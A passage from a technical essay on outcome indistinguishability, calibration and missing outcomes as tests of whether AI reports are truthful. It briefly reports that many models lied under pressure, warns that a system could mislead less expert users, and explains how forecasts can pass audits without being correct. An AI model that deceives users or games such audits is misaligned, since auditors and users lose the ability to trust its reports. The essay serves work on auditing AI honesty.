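# Observable ground truth as the limit of test-based definitions of truthful AI reports

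## What does it mean to test an AI's reports against outcomes?

A *report* is any claim an AI system makes about the world, with or without a probability attached, such as that a patient has a 70% chance of living another five years, that a borrower will repay, or that a treaty came into force in 1968. One way to decide which reports deserve trust is to define a trustworthy report by a test. A checker compares the outcomes the system predicts with the outcomes that occur, and the system passes if no checker in some chosen class can tell the two apart. The most developed definition of this kind is outcome indistinguishability (OI), from theoretical computer science, which Dwork, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). OI applies only to claims whose outcomes someone eventually observes and records.

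That restriction makes it useful to distinguish a claim's ground truth from the record. The *ground truth* is the claim's actual truth value, whether or not anyone ever learns it. The *record* is the data an auditor has about what happened. If a coin rolls down a drain and nobody sees how it lands, the claim that it landed heads has a ground truth, but the record is empty.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

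A neighbour who says that the pharmacy closes at eight is truthful if it does close at eight, whatever she believes. She is honest if what she says matches what she believes. If she read the hours off an old sign and the pharmacy now closes at six, she was honest even though her statement is false.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) define an AI system as truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. (A system that never states anything satisfies both definitions.) They prefer truthfulness as a public standard, largely because an outsider can check it without a theory of what a machine believes. They also worry that if training rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. And a large system may have no single believer, much as a company can mislead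 the public through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be false.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a language model's honesty separately from its accuracy, which it defines as the correctness of the model's beliefs. Among the models tested, larger ones were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models lied when pressured to lie.

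Calibration is a property of a series of probability forecasts, not of any single one. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which she gave a 60% chance of rain, on 20% of the days for which she gave 20%, and likewise for every other probability she gives. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that a forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is perfectly calibrated, and that two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same day, because each number is an average over a different set of days. Calibration also doesn't guarantee honesty, because a forecaster can stay calibrated by reporting the long-run average even when she privately expects a dry day.

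### Scoring a probability

Calibration alone is easy to get, so an examiner needs a measure that also rewards saying as much as one knows. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the standard one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that forecasters graded by arbitrary schemes learn to game them by forecasting something other than what they expect. In the form now usual for yes/no events, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

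Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30% and is scored by squared error, where lower is better. If she reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 10%, it worsens to 0.25, and if she reports 0%, to 0.30. She expects her best score from reporting what she believes, which makes this a *proper scoring rule*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as one that assigns a number to a forecast and the event that occurs. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well.

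Developers of language models now use the same method in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes models that state a confidence with each answer, and proper scoring rules that grade that confidence against a known correct answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) defines the reward as 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A wrong answer therefore earns −0.64 when given with 80% confidence, but only −0.01 with 10% confidence.

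A score can rank forecasters without showing whether any of them is good. In an example from Brier's paper, ten real forecasts covered ten days, three of which had rain. Saying 30% every day would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecaster did better, scoring about 0.095. (Brier's scale adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures, 0.42 and 0.19, are twice these.) If each day had independently had a 30% chance of rain, 0.21 would have been the best possible expected score. The forecaster did so much better that the chance of rain presumably varied from day to day, which would make 0.21 a poor score. Without a better forecaster for comparison, nobody could have known it was poor. As Gopalan and Hu explain, expected squared error combines the predictor's distance from the real probabilities with the randomness of the events, and the data do not show how large each part is.

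### Outcome indistinguishability

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) judges a program's predictions by whether outcomes simulated from them can be told apart from real ones, rather than by how low their score is. It responds to an old puzzle about the probability of a single event. Suppose a program gives a cancer patient a 70% chance of surviving five years. She will either survive or not, and it happens only once. If the program used only her age and the shape of her tumour, 70% could mean that seven in ten patients of her type survive. But a modern program may also use her genome, which makes her the only patient of her type, so the 70% can no longer be read as a frequency. Dwork and colleagues therefore set aside what her real probability is, and whether she has one. Their test is whether tossing a coin for each patient, weighted by the program's prediction, would produce a pattern of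 survivals and deaths that looks any different from the real one.

The definition has three parts, called nature, the predictor and the distinguisher. *Nature* is whatever process produces real cases and outcomes. It is represented by a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}^*$ over pairs $(i, o_i^*)$, where $i$ is a case, such as a patient's file, and $o_i^*$ is 1 if that patient survived and 0 if not. The definition works whether this process is random or deterministic. The *predictor* $\tilde{p}$ is a function that gives each case $i$ a number $\tilde{p}_i$ between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the outcome will be 1. The predictor defines a second distribution, $\mathcal{D}(\tilde{p})$. A sample from it is a case drawn from nature, with the real outcome replaced by a substitute $\tilde{o}_i$ that equals 1 with probability $\tilde{p}_i$. The *distinguisher* $A$ is an algorithm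 that receives a case with one outcome, either real or substitute, and outputs 1 or 0.

A predictor satisfies OI with respect to a class $\mathcal{A}$ of distinguishers, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if for every $A$ in the class

$$\Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^*}\, A(i, o_i^*; \tilde{p}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\tilde{p})}\, A(i, \tilde{o}_i; \tilde{p}) \,\Big| \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average output of $A$ over the distribution written beside it. Since $A$ outputs only 1 or 0, the left term is how often it outputs 1 on real outcomes, and the right term is how often it does so on outcomes drawn from the predictor. The gap between them is the distinguisher's *advantage*. The vertical bars take its absolute size because 1 and 0 are arbitrary labels, so the direction of the gap doesn't matter. The $\tilde{p}$ after the semicolon stands for whatever access $A$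 has to the predictor. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the two frequencies may differ by at most one percentage point for every distinguisher in the class.

What passing the test shows depends on the class of distinguishers. Suppose half the patients will certainly live and half will certainly die, but no efficient algorithm can tell from the files which are which. A predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance then passes against every efficient distinguisher, so a predictor can pass without being right. At the other extreme, if the class contains a distinguisher for every possible subset of patients, only predictors very close to the true probabilities can pass, but most of those distinguishers would take far too much computation to run. The useful classes lie between these extremes, with distinguishers varied enough to make the test demanding but efficient enough to run.

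### Four levels of access

The difficulty of the test also depends on how much of the predictor the distinguisher can inspect. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival. The board receives historical patient files, each with either the real outcome or one drawn from the program's prediction.

At the lowest level, *no-access OI*, the board sees only the files and outcomes. Suppose every patient has an even chance. A program that randomly assigned 0% to some patients and 100% to others would still pass, because to a board that cannot reconstruct the assignment, outcomes drawn from those probabilities look like tosses of a fair coin.

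Under *sample-access OI*, each file also includes the program's prediction for that patient. The random program now fails because, among patients it gave a 100% chance of survival, half died in the real files and none died in the drawn ones.

*Oracle-access OI* lets the board run the program on any patient, such as people who resemble the one in the file but are not in the sample. The extra power comes from choosing those queries based on the file. If the board has to make all its queries beforehand and can keep only a short summary of the answers, a somewhat larger class of sample-access distinguishers can do everything the board can. *Code-access OI* lets the board read the program's code.

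A predictor may have to be far larger to pass when distinguishers can query it or read its code. When they have no access or only sample access, it never needs to be much bigger than the distinguishers. If they are circuits of size $s$, a predictor of size on the order of $s/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, however complicated Nature is. Once distinguishers can query the predictor, the size of the known construction grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^2$. "Outcome Indistinguishability" proves that some growth of this sort is unavoidable, assuming that a well-studied graph-counting problem is as hard as computer scientists believe. Because queries allow much stronger tests for the same computing effort, the paper argues that people who audit risk scores, such as those used by American courts, should be able to query the algorithm as well as examine its past predictions.

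All four levels concern the distinguisher's access to the predictor. Rothblum, one of the five researchers who devised OI, stresses in a shorter overview, *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, that the distinguisher does not get Nature's true probabilities at any level, since nobody can know them.

### An audit that passes overall and fails on a subgroup

Suppose the board holds 1,000 files and these are the whole population, so chance variation can be ignored. The program gave half the patients an 80% chance of survival and the other half 40%. Two hundred of the patients had a history of heart disease.

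| Program's prediction | All patients | Of whom survived | Patients with heart disease | Of whom survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| 40% | 500 | 200 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |

The program is perfectly calibrated over the whole population. A distinguisher that outputs 1 whenever the patient survived does so for 60% of the real outcomes and 60% of the drawn ones, so its advantage is zero. The average prediction for the heart patients is also right, since the predictions imply 80 + 40 = 120 survivors and 120 survived. But the predictions are worthless for these patients, because those given an 80% chance of survival survived no more often than those given 40%.

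To expose this, the board can use a distinguisher that outputs 1 exactly when the patient had heart disease, survived, and had a prediction of 80%. It outputs 1 for 60 of 1,000 files with the real outcomes and for an average of 80 of 1,000 with the drawn outcomes. The advantage is 0.02, so the program fails if the tolerance is 0.01. This distinguisher needs the prediction in the file. Without it, the board could count surviving heart patients and find that they made up 12% of files with either set of outcomes, unless one of its distinguishers could work out from the rest of the file who had received the 80% prediction.

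The program lacks *multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, within every group and for every value $v$ it assigns there, the share of members with outcome 1 among those assigned $v$ is close to $v$. (The definition exempts very thin slices, which have too little data to judge.) The groups may overlap. In one of the paper's examples, a lender's algorithm gives every applicant from a poor community the same low chance of repaying. If that number matches the community's average, the algorithm is calibrated there, but it still turns away applicants who would have repaid.

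Requiring calibration on every possible group would amount to requiring perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a limited sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require it only on groups that a bounded computation can identify from the data on file. They use an example of two cities to show why this is reasonable. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than B's, though they were just as sunny. She is right, but the forecaster did nothing wrong, because nobody could have identified in advance which days would turn out sunny.

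Multicalibration and sample-access OI are equivalent requirements. In the audit, the distinguisher's advantage of 0.02 is the share of all patients who had heart disease and a prediction of 80% (0.1) multiplied by the calibration gap among them (0.2). Any calibration failure on a group of reasonable size therefore gives the board a distinguisher that detects it. Conversely, for any distinguisher that receives a file, an outcome and a prediction, the files on which it would output 1 form a group for each combination of outcome and prediction. Dwork and colleagues show that the distinguisher's advantage cannot exceed the sum of the calibration gaps on all such groups, each weighted by its size. If every gap is small, the advantage must be small as well.

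The translation loses precision because it divides by the size of small slices. To guarantee calibration within 10 percentage points on groups as small as a fifth of the population, for a predictor rounded to ten possible values, the theorem requires a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.0002. An auditor who cares about particular groups therefore has a reason to test them directly.

The proof that suitable predictors exist also gives a procedure for correcting predictions. It starts by predicting 50% for everyone, finds a distinguisher with an advantage above $\varepsilon$, shifts the predictions on the cases where the distinguisher's output depends on the outcome, and repeats. In the audit, one such step would lower the prediction for the 100 heart patients by half the advantage, from 80% to 79%. Every step brings the predictions measurably closer to Nature's probabilities, so the process ends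 after a number of steps on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The size and direction of each shift come from comparing the predictions with real outcomes.

### From survival odds to AI reports in general

*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond yes/no outcomes to outcomes from large discrete or continuous ranges, where the link with multicalibration still holds but is subtler. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that produces such predictions one after another, even if an adversary picks the data. Its examples include predicting the joint rainfall in all fifty US states and the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

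The token example brings the definition close to language models, but not yet to the claims they make. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a related guarantee: a model with sufficiently low training loss produces text that no recurrent neural network of bounded size can distinguish from the training data within a window of fixed length. Because the outcomes are tokens, this test measures whether the model's text resembles its training text, not whether its sentences are true. A model that reproduces the habits of its training text, including common misconceptions, does well on it.

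To test reports, we have to choose the outcome differently. Let the case be a question together with its context, including who is asking. Let the outcome be 1 if the system's answer is true and 0 if it is false, and let the prediction be the probability the system attaches to its answer, with 100% for a flat assertion. OI then becomes a standard for what an AI system tells people, with several of the features that Evans and colleagues want. Third parties could verify compliance without deciding what the system believes, and regulators could tighten the standard over time by lowering $\varepsilon$ or enlarging the class of distinguishers. OI also fits their proposed minimum rule that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a contemporary system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false, because if a distinguisher can find a pattern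 of error with little compute, the developer could have found it too.

The protection for subgroups matters here as much as it does in medicine. Evans and colleagues warn that a conversational system could tell the truth to knowledgeable users, who would notice a falsehood, but mislead those who know least. A check of average accuracy might miss this, but a distinguisher that takes into account who is asking could catch it, provided somebody had established which answers were true.

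In the formula, that proviso is the symbol $o_i^*$ in the left-hand term. Given a supply of cases, an auditor can compute the right-hand term on their own by running the predictor and tossing weighted coins. The left-hand term needs the real outcome, which even full access to the predictor's code doesn't supply. The same quantity appears in Brier's score as the 1 or 0 for whether it rained, and in the training of language models as the known correct answer. In Farina and Perdomo's setup, the learner commits to a prediction in each round before Nature reveals the outcome. For an AI's reports, $o_i^*$ is the ground truth of the claim, and an auditor can get it only from the record.

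## What does passing the test show when every outcome is recorded?

Even if the medical board has as many files as it wants, each with the real outcome recorded, a program can pass the board's test while being wrong about every patient.

### The hidden halves

In the extreme case from Dwork and colleagues, half the patients will certainly live, half will certainly die, and no efficient observer can tell the halves apart. This could happen if every file contained the word "lives" or "dies" in encrypted form and the board didn't have the key. The file would then determine the outcome, but nobody on the board could work it out in a reasonable time.

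The predictor that passes by giving every patient a 50% chance of survival is off by 50 percentage points on each one. A distinguisher could detect this only by finding a sizeable group of patients whose survival rate differs from 50%. An algorithm that could find such a group could also guess better than chance which half a patient is in, which no efficient algorithm can do.

A program that had the key could decrypt every outcome, and it would also pass if it reported 50% for everyone. So passing shows neither that a system is honest nor that its predictions are right. Access to the code could change this, because the board might find the key in the program and decrypt the files. A distinguisher that outputs 1 when the file reads "lives" and the patient survived would then output 1 for half of the real outcomes but only a quarter of the drawn ones.

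Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce an "incorrect model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection". They compare this with pseudorandom number generation, in which a simple deterministic program replaces real randomness without any efficient observer noticing. OI reverses this by using a simple random model in place of a Nature that may follow complicated deterministic laws.

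### Why the predictor can be simpler than Nature

Nature's complexity doesn't appear in the $s/\varepsilon^2$ bound on the predictor's size under sample access, and the correction procedure explains why.

Measure the distance between the predictor and Nature by the average squared difference between their probabilities. Since the procedure starts at 50% for everyone, the distance is at most 0.25 at the outset, however complicated Nature is. Each correction shifts some predictions by half the successful distinguisher's advantage $\Delta$, which reduces the distance by at least

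$$2\cdot\frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\Delta-\Big(\frac{\Delta}{2}\Big)^2=\frac{3}{4}\Delta^2 .$$

Because $\Delta$ is always larger than $\varepsilon$, there can be at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, or about 3,300 for a tolerance of 0.01. Each one adds roughly one distinguisher's worth of circuitry to the predictor. (If distinguishers can query the predictor about other patients, each correction has to include several copies of the whole current predictor, which is why the size then grows exponentially.)

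The predictor may still be far from Nature when the procedure stops. With the hidden halves, the procedure stops before making any correction, and the predictor's distance from Nature is 0.25, the largest possible.

### Forecasters who know nothing

The board audits a fixed program, whereas an older literature in statistics and economics studies a forecaster who announces a probability every day and sees the outcome before making the next forecast. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats this as a game against Nature. If the forecaster's method is predictable, Nature can win by making it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But if the forecaster can randomise, she can bring her stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as she likes, whatever the weather does and even if she knows no meteorology.

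Foster and Hart (2023) say this casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise. In their example, it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, though their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A slightly better check, using a distinguisher that knows whether the date is odd or even, would easily catch the second forecaster.

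Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that for any test that does not reject a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster has a method for producing forecasts that pass on every sequence of outcomes. The test can otherwise be any rule that takes the sequence of forecasts and outcomes and returns "pass" or "reject".

The proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, she could announce the true probabilities and would very probably pass. The theorem implies that she can do equally well without that knowledge, by using a single randomised method that works against every strategy. The proof doesn't show how to construct this method. Shmaya extended the result to every Borel test, a technical class that covers practically any test anyone could write down.

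### Tests and distinguishers

Dwork and colleagues explain how a distinguisher differs from a test in this sense. A forecaster wants the highest possible probability of passing a test. A distinguisher's output of 1 is neither good nor bad, and all that matters is how much thechance of a 1 differs between real outcomes and outcomes drawn from the predictor. A test must also be fair to a truthful forecaster in every possible world, so an ignorant forecaster has to do only as well as a truthful one would in the world where the test is hardest to pass, whereas a distinguisher compares the predictor with the actual world.

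Suppose a distinguisher estimates the difference between the survival rates of two groups of patients and outputs 0 with probability equal to that difference. This distinguisher is useful because it checks whether the predictor reproduces the actual difference, but it would make a poor test because a truthful forecaster would often fail it in a world where the groups differ.

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can pass the test without knowing anything about Nature. This is because sample-access OI is equivalent to multicalibration, a collection of calibration tests that such a forecaster can pass.

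### Defensive forecasting

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains how to pass the test using a method that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005, in which the forecaster chooses each prediction to offset her past errors. In the simplest version, she only has to make her average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. She then forecasts 100% if it rained the day before and 0% if it didn't. After $T$ days, her average is within $1/T$ of the real frequency. If it rains every other day, starting with the first, her average is still that accurate even though she is wrong every day.

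A distinguisher that sees her forecasts would catch her, so the full method handles many checks at once. Each check is a feature $\Phi_j(x,p)$, a number computed from the case $x$ and the forecast $p$, such as 1 for heart patients and 0 for everyone else. After each outcome $y$, the forecaster adds $(y-p)\,\Phi_j(x,p)$ to a running total $R_j$. A total near zero means that her errors on that check have cancelled out. For the next case she computes

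$$S(p)=\sum_j R_j\,\Phi_j(x,p)$$

and looks for a forecast at which $S(p)=0$. If $S(1)\ge 0$ she can simply say 100%, and if $S(0)\le 0$ she can say 0%. Otherwise $S$ changes sign somewhere in between, and a binary search finds the place. In each case $(y-p)\,S(p)\le 0$ for both possible outcomes, so the new error cannot reinforce the old ones. The sum of the squared totals then grows by at most a constant $M^2$ per round, where $M^2$ is the largest possible value of the sum of the squared features. After $T$ rounds, the average error on every check is at most $M/\sqrt{T}$. With $M=1$, it takes 10,000 rounds to get below 0.01.

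Perdomo and Recht prove that these forecasts satisfy an online version of OI. If the effect of the outcome on a distinguisher's output is a weighted sum of the features, the distinguisher's average output on real outcomes differs from its average on drawn outcomes by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. This holds even if an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. (The features must vary continuously with the forecast. A check on days with a forecast of exactly 70% doesn't, so for ordinary calibration the method also rounds the forecasts at random.)

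A forecaster can pass a weak enough check without looking at the outcomes. Suppose she has to name a temperature each morning, and the day's high must stay below it 90% of the time. Perdomo and Recht point out that she can meet this target without any temperature data by naming an impossibly high temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth. She would fail a separate check of the days with low forecasts.

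Farina and Perdomo extend the method to generative models, which output whole distributions, and the error also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their rainfall model passes checks on how rain in one state correlates with rain in another, such as Massachusetts and Rhode Island. They state that the method doesn't guarantee that the model is statistically close to the truth. In another of their examples, fixed equations govern a hidden state that produces the observations. The method generates observations that pass the distinguishers' checks without recovering the equations.

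A good record therefore doesn't show that the next forecast will be good unless we also assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Perdomo and Recht show that the guarantee carries over to new cases if all the cases are random draws from one fixed population. The medical board relies on that assumption when its audit uses past patients to judge predictions for future ones.

### What passing rules out

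Passing still guarantees something that good performance on other measures doesn't. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) compares a version of OI with omniprediction, the property of doing at least about as well as every rule in a benchmark class under many different loss functions. In the hidden-halves case, a predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival does as well as any efficient rule. A predictor that assigns 100% to the patients who will live and 50% to those who will die is at least as close to the truth on every patient, so it does as well too. But its average prediction is 75%, while only half the patients survive. The paper uses this kind of construction to prove that an omnipredictor's average can be off by 25 percentage points. Its version of OI doesn't allow this, since it requires a form of calibration and correct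 averages on groups.

The example also shows that OI doesn't rank predictors by accuracy. The second predictor has a Brier score of 0.125, half that of the first, yet a distinguisher that just counts survivors rejects it with an advantage of 0.25. The second predictor fails because its errors all go in one direction, while the first predictor's larger errors cancel out in every group that an efficient distinguisher can pick out.

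A predictor that passes today may also fail later. Suppose researchers discover a blood marker that separates the hidden halves and add it to the files. A distinguisher can then use the marker, and the predictor that assigns everyone 50% has to improve. Dwork and colleagues propose restarting the correction procedure from the current predictor whenever new information is added to the files. Every correction still brings the predictor closer to Nature, so only a limited number of such discoveries can force a substantial change.

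### Using one predictor to refute another

A rival predictor can expose errors that the board's own distinguishers miss. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) starts from two predictors that differ substantially on many cases. It splits those cases by which predictor is higher and takes the larger group. The two predictors' averages on that group differ, so the real frequency cannot be close to both, and the data will refute at least one of them.

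Suppose one program predicts a 50% chance of survival for every patient, while a second predicts 90% for half the patients and 10% for the rest. In the 90% group, their average predictions differ by 40 points, so at least one program is off by 20 points or more. If everyone in that group survived, the first program is further off, and raising its predictions there to 100% cuts its overall Brier score from 0.25 to 0.125. The second program's predictions have then identified a group that no efficient distinguisher could have found from the files alone. If only half the group survived, the second program's predictions there were too high and have to come down to 50%.

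Repeating this comparison makes the predictors more accurate until they nearly agree on almost every case. The procedure needs fresh data, but the amount doesn't depend on how complicated the predictors are. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes a later version that also brings them to agree on the best action for each person. Roth and colleagues suggest spending more time on the few patients for whom the predictors still differ, or consulting a panel of experts.

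Comparing forecasters partly answers Sandroni. Roth and colleagues cite earlier work showing that no test can reliably identify an ignorant forecaster on her own, but a comparison can distinguish her from one who knows the true probabilities.

But they stress that the procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. They compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time. No outcome data could distinguish these worlds. And if two programs both predict 50% for everyone, the procedure stops immediately because there is no disagreement to investigate, even if the population is really split into the hidden halves.

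When they do disagree, the board has to find out how many patients in the disputed group survived. Without those outcomes, it knows that at least one program is wrong, but not which.

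## What can the test say when some outcomes are never recorded?

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, each with 70% confidence, and an auditor can check only 600 of them. Of those 600, 420 are true, so the checked claims match the system's stated confidence exactly. The other 400 claims are also true or false, but nobody ever finds out which, and all of them could be false.

### Two worlds with the same record

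Suppose the system makes the same claims in two worlds, and the auditor checks the same 600 with the same results. Of the 400 unchecked claims, 280 are true in world A and none are true in world B.

A distinguisher that outputs 1 whenever a claim is true does so for 70% of the real outcomes in world A and 42% in world B. On outcomes drawn from the system's stated confidence, it outputs 1 for 70% in both worlds. Its advantage is therefore zero in world A and 0.28 in world B, so the system badly violates OI in world B. The system satisfies OI in world A if the true claims there are scattered so that no other distinguisher in the class can tell the real outcomes from the drawn ones.

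No audit can tell which of these worlds it is in. The proof follows directly from the definition of OI:

1. OI is a property of a predictor and a world together. The definition that Dwork and colleagues give begins by fixing Nature's distribution, so the same predictor can satisfy it in one world and violate it in another.
2. An audit is a procedure $V$ that takes a record $R$ and a predictor $\tilde{p}$, perhaps with its full code and some random numbers, and returns a verdict.
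3. Take two worlds whose records $R_A$ and $R_B$ have the same distribution, although the unrecorded truths differ. Everything that goes into the audit then has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does the verdict:

$$\Pr[V(R_A,\tilde{p})=\text{pass}]=\Pr[V(R_B,\tilde{p})=\text{pass}].$$

If the audit has a 95% chance of passing the system in world A, where the system should pass, it has the same chance of passing it in world B, where the system should fail. A stricter audit that passes the system only 5% of the time in world B would wrongly reject it 95% of the time in world A. So the audit cannot certify the system's reports about unrecorded outcomes.

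A board with the key or enough computing power could have told the hidden halves apart, but here even unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the audit has the same data in both worlds. Moving up the four levels of access doesn't help either, because the predictor's code is also identical in both.

A system trained in world B could well have turned out differently if it learned from data the auditor has never seen, and its code might then contain traces of the truth. But the auditor can use those traces only with an additional assumption about how the code depends on the truth. The auditor cannot confirm from the checked claims that this assumption holds for the unchecked ones.

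### Worst-case bounds

The auditor still knows that between 42% and 82% of the 1,000 claims are true. At least 420 are true, and at most 820 are, because 180 of the checked claims were false.

These limits are called *worst-case bounds*. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them from the law of total probability. Let $y$ be 1 if a claim is true, and let $z$ be 1 if the auditor has checked it. Then

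$$P(y=1)=\underbrace{P(y=1\mid z=1)}_{0.7}\,\underbrace{P(z=1)}_{0.6}+\underbrace{P(y=1\mid z=0)}_{\text{unknown}}\,\underbrace{P(z=0)}_{0.4}.$$

The unknown term could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives 0.42, and setting it to 1 gives 0.82. The width of this range is always $P(z=0)$, the share of missing outcomes.

A bigger sample doesn't narrow the range. If the system made a million claims and the auditor checked 600,000 and found the same success rate, the range would still run from 42% to 82%. Manski traces this point to the econometrician Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished statistical imprecision, which shrinks as observations accumulate, from identification problems, which remain even if we know the distribution of the record exactly. A quantity is *identifiable* if that distribution, together with stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. If several values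 are compatible with the distribution, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the quantity partially identified.

Partial identification can be enough to reject a system. If the system had made the same claims with 90% confidence, the auditor could fail it without checking anything else, because at most 82% of the claims are true, which would make the advantage at least 0.08. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) argues more generally that identification isn't all or nothing.

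Certifying a system is much harder. If a share $m$ of the outcomes is missing, the real frequency of true claims could lie anywhere in a range of width $m$. It could therefore be at least $m/2$ away from the system's average confidence, whatever that average is. To certify that the two are within 0.01 of each other without further assumptions, the auditor would have to check at least 98% of the claims.

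The problem is worse for small groups. If the auditor has checked a tenth of the system's medical claims, the range for those claims is 90 points wide. If the auditor has checked none of a group's claims, the range runs from 0% to 100%. OI therefore protects subgroups least when the auditor has checked only a small share of their claims.

Many researchers have found such ranges too wide to be worth reporting. In the 1950s, the statistician William Cochran considered using them for surveys with missing answers, but he later dropped the idea for this reason. Manski thinks the width is informative, and objects to the usual alternative of adopting whatever assumption produces a single number. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility," inferences become less credible as their assumptions become stronger.

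### Missing at random

The simplest assumption is that the unchecked claims are true as often as the checked ones, which would make the overall share 70%. An auditor can justify this by choosing at random which claims to check, provided that every chosen claim can be checked. The 600 checked claims are then a random sample, and only sampling error remains. But if people choose what to check for their own reasons, the assumption needs other support.

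Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, set out the standard terms. Outcomes are missing completely at random if the chance of observing one is the same for every case. They are *missing at random* if that chance depends on what is in the case's file, but not on the outcome once we know the file. In symbols, with $x$ for the file,

$$P(z=1\mid x,y)=P(z=1\mid x).$$

Otherwise they are missing not at random. (The middle term is confusing, because outcomes that are "missing at random" can be missing in a very regular pattern, as long as the file explains it.)

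If outcomes are missing at random, the auditor can correct for uneven checking by *reweighting*. Suppose half the 1,000 claims were easy to check and half were hard.

| Kind of claim | Made | Checked | Found true | Weight of each check | Estimated true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 400 | 340 (85%) | 1.25 | 425 |
| Hard | 500 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 2.5 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 420 (70%) | | 625 |

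An easy claim had an 80% chance of being checked, so each checked one stands for 1/0.8 = 1.25 claims. A hard claim had a 40% chance, so each checked one stands for 2.5. With these weights, an estimated 62.5% of all the claims are true. The system looked calibrated only because the auditor had mostly checked claims the system was good at.

Weighting also requires every kind of case to have some chance of being checked, an assumption called positivity or overlap. If the auditor never checks hard claims, their weight is 1 divided by 0, which is undefined. If the auditor checks one in 500, each result stands for 500 claims, and the estimate varies widely depending on which claims are checked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only when outcomes are missing at random given the file and overlap is strict, meaning that no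 kind of case has a chance of observation too close to zero. Without those assumptions, it obtains bounds.

A predictor can also have some of this correction built in. *HappyMap* (2023) describes a result by Kim and colleagues about predictors that are multicalibrated over a collection of reweightings instead of groups. If the collection includes the weights that would turn the recorded population into a new one, the predictor's estimates of averages also hold for the new population, even though nobody knew those weights during training. A theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends this from averages to multicalibration itself. Both results concern covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but a case with a given file has the same chance of each outcome as before. For checked and unchecked claims, this is the missing-at-random assumption again, so an auditor who uses multicalibration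 still has to make that assumption, even though they don't have to estimate the weights.

Some weaker assumptions also narrow the range without reducing it to a point. In one of Manski's examples, three clinicians' records put patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If we assume that the three treat similar patients, the true figure must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The lower limit comes from the clinician with the widest range. But this works only if the patients are similar, and we can't confirm that from any of the three records.

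### Selective labels

Outcomes often go unrecorded because of a decision someone made about the case. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him, and a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this situation, using "label" in the machine-learning sense of a recorded outcome.

The missing-at-random assumption fails here if the decision-maker knows something relevant that isn't in the file. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but the judge notices that one has brought his family and employer to court, and releases only him. If such defendants are more likely to return, the released defendants will return more often than the detained ones would have, and weights computed from the files can't correct for this. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved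 Confounding* (2022) points out that many existing methods for selectively observed data assume that the file accounts for the decision.

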